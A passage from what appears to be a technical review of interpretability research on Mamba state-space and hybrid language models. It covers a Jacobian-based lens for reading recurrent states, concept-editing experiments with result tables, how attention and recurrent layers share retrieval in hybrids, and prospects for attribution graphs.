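Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether the inputs to this state represent names as directions. They averaged the input for each name and position, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model's output favored the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the three first mentions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the repeated names. Mamba therefore seems to mark a name as repeated before layer 39, but the researchers did not find out how.

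Automated circuit searches also worked, producing a sparse graph of connections that kept 88% accuracy on new prompts. But the graph doesn't show what most of the connections do, and the role of layer 15 is unknown. The GPT-2 study produced a more detailed explanation, partly because researchers could check what each head attended to.

### Reading the state with a lens

Paulo and colleagues steered with the state but didn't decode it. Wang and Reid did so by extending the Jacobian lens, which uses average responses to small changes to read words from a vector. Let $Z$ be the sum of the final stream vectors at the current and later tokens. The state lens for a layer is the average over prompts and positions of

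$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_t}\,C_t + \frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,A_{t+1},$$

where the lists $C_t$ and $A_{t+1}$ stand for the corresponding matrices over all channels. The first term covers what the layer reads out now, and the second covers what its state passes to the next token. Multiplying the state by this average gives a vector in the coordinates of the final stream, which the model's normalisation and unembedding turn into word scores. A joint lens scales the stream's and the state's results to length one and adds them.

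Wang and Reid fitted lenses on 1,000 prompts for Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B and two versions of Mamba-3 1.5B. They then tested whether each lens could find a known intermediate concept that was not the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the concept ranks near the top of the vocabulary in some layer. The table shows the scores for Mamba-2.

| Task | Logit lens, stream | Tuned lens, stream | J-lens, stream | J-lens, state | J-lens, both |
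|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens scored higher than every stream lens on all six tasks. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens, its scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the state's size does not explain the result. The result is weakest for poetry, because the shuffled state still scored 0.049. On the stream alone, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on three tasks, so the advantage it had in Claude Sonnet 4.5 held only partly in Mamba-2.

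The other models gave similar but less uniform results. The better of two kinds of state lens beat the stream's J-lens on five tasks in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3, and four in the other. Adding the stream and state readings beat the stream reading alone on at least five tasks in every Mamba model.

Mamba's state contains information from earlier tokens, but the stream lens reads only one token's vector. The same lens would also miss a transformer's cache, so these scores don't show that more information is hidden in Mamba than in a transformer. A fair comparison would give the transformer's lens the earlier stream vectors, from which the cache is computed.

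The state lens can detect a concept in parts of the text where the stream shows no sign of it. Given "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", Mamba-2 correctly answers "Canada". At layer 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the stream, "Seattle" was outside the top 100 at every layer throughout "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. By contrast, for a question about the month of the emerald birthstone, "May" appeared in the stream near the end but never reached the state lens's top 100.

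To measure persistence without choosing examples, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared in the state lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. These counts include only what the lens can find and depend heavily on how many layers it covers. Mamba-2's count was only 3.1 when the lens covered 23 of its layers instead of 63.

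### Editing along state directions

Wang and Reid next tested whether lens directions could change the output. Let $a$ be the unit direction of the original concept, $b$ that of the new one, and $x$ either the stream vector or the state. An earlier method added $(a^\top x)(b - a)$. If $a^\top x$ is negative, this pushes $x$ away from the new concept. Their sign-guarded method uses the size of the projection without its sign:

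$$x' = x + |a^\top x|\,(b - a).$$

The edit was tested on two kinds of question. In the first, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and an edit from "Canada" to "Brazil" succeeded if "Brazil" entered the five most likely next tokens. In the second, the model had to use the concept to answer. For example, an edit from "Brazil" to "Mexico" in a question about a country's language should make the model answer "Spanish". The models also included Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Each column shows where the edit was made.

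| Model | Naming: stream | Naming: state | Naming: both | Using, of 90: stream | Using, of 90: state | Using, of 90: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 93% | 65% | 96% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 87% | 77% | 99% | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 98% | 91% | 93% | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 97% | 79% | 100% | 16 | 5 | 1 |

Editing only the state made the models name a chosen concept most of the time. State edits along random directions of the same length succeeded less than 3% of the time. Exchanging the amounts of $a$ and $b$ in the state, a method from the original J-lens work, succeeded at most 7% of the time. The guarded edits can be larger than these exchanges, so the comparison does not show which method works better for edits of the same size.

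Getting the models to use the new concept was much harder. They often gave the concept itself, answering "Mexico" where the question called for "Spanish". Part of the difficulty is that these are small models. The three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested answer 16 times, but editing the stream as well reduced this to zero. Wang and Reid do not identify the cause.

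A model does not necessarily depend on a state that can be read. In another experiment, up to ten of the lens directions that best described the state were removed in each of Mamba-2's middle layers. All 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. The model may have used other directions in the state, or the same information in the stream.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

In a hybrid model, information from earlier text can be stored in the recurrent states or in the attention layers' cache. Two studies from 2026 examined what the recurrent layers and the attention layers each do.

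Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The model has 32 layers, with three recurrent layers before each attention layer. When they cut the model off at different depths, it could not find the value until they included layer 19, an attention layer.

They then took two prompts with the same list but different questions. At the last token, they copied the output of the recurrent layers just before layer 19 from the first prompt into the second. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers never did this. Copying the recurrent state also redirected the answer. So attention looks up the value, but recurrent layers supply the query that determines which value it looks up.

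Removing the same group of layers left accuracy at 100%, because later attention layers found the answer instead, much as backup heads do in GPT-2. That accuracy was misleading, since layer 19's attention to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. In Granite 4.0 1B, which lacks such a backup, removing the corresponding group cut accuracy to zero.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first identify Alice as the owner. They copied the last token's stream vector from one story into a second story where Alice was somewhere else, and the model's preference shifted towards Alice's location in the second story. The vector therefore carried the name to look up, not only the finished answer.

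Across twelve models, this effect was strongest just before an attention layer and fell after that layer. In Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 86 to 95% of the shift from name to answer, depending on the task, even though only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. A linear probe could still read the name afterwards, even in models where copying the vector no longer had the effect.

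Recurrent layers sometimes look up information themselves. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the recurrent states after the last attention layer, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in some hybrids. Three of the seven models tested showed no effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. An analyst who wants to account for all the information a hybrid can use therefore has to include the recurrent states, even when attention does most of the retrieval.

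### Could freezing make attribution graphs possible?

To build an attribution graph for a transformer, analysts freeze its attention patterns and normalisation. In a Mamba layer, they could freeze $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$, the gate and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. Leaving out the convolution, which is already linear, a vector in the stream at token $j$ would then reach a later token $t$ through the matrix

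$$W_{\text{out}}\;\mathrm{diag}\big(g_t \odot \kappa_{tj} \odot \sigma_j\big)\;W_{\text{in}}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gate, $\sigma_j$ is the SiLU factor, and $\kappa_{tj}$ contains the weights from the unrolled state equation, one per channel. This matrix replaces the head's $A_{ij}W_O W_V$ in the edge formula. In the toy example, the weight is still 0.8, so the edge from the earlier feature to the MLP's feature is still 1.6.

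*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same approximation for a simpler purpose, scoring how much each input token contributed to a prediction. They treated $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and the SiLU factor as constants. The gate needs a different rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so ordinary gradients count the contribution twice. They gave each quantity half the credit, which worked better in their tests than holding one constant. On Mamba-130M, the token scores then added up to nearly the model's output, whereas the totals from ordinary gradients were often far off.

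The software change would be small. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the circuit-tracer library already freezes parts of a transformer by blocking gradients through them, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did the same for Mamba. But their method doesn't produce features or edges between them, and nobody seems to have published an attribution graph for a state-space model yet. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

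Choosing the nodes would be harder. In a hybrid with MLP or mixture-of-experts layers, analysts could train transcoders for those layers as usual. *Towards Universality* notes that a single Mamba block performs the roles of both attention and an MLP, so a pure Mamba model has no separate MLP for a transcoder to imitate. Its features would have to come from another source, such as sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream or, as in *WriteSAE* (2026), on the recurrent state.

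The graph would also leave out why the layer kept, wrote or read what it did, because the parameters that determine this are frozen. Some of this should be recoverable, since $B_j$ and $C_t$ are linear in the layer's inputs at tokens $j$ and $t$, apart from a step size that also scales the write. If the step size and decay are held constant, each weight $\kappa_{tj}$ splits into terms for pairs of features, as an attention score does. No softmax follows, so the terms add up to the weight itself.

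In hybrid models, freezing attention would hide the mechanism that Zeng and colleagues found, in which the recurrent layers affected the answer by setting the query of a later attention layer. A useful graph for these models would have to trace the attention scores back to the recurrent layers, and researchers would have to test it while letting both the attention patterns and the state parameters change.
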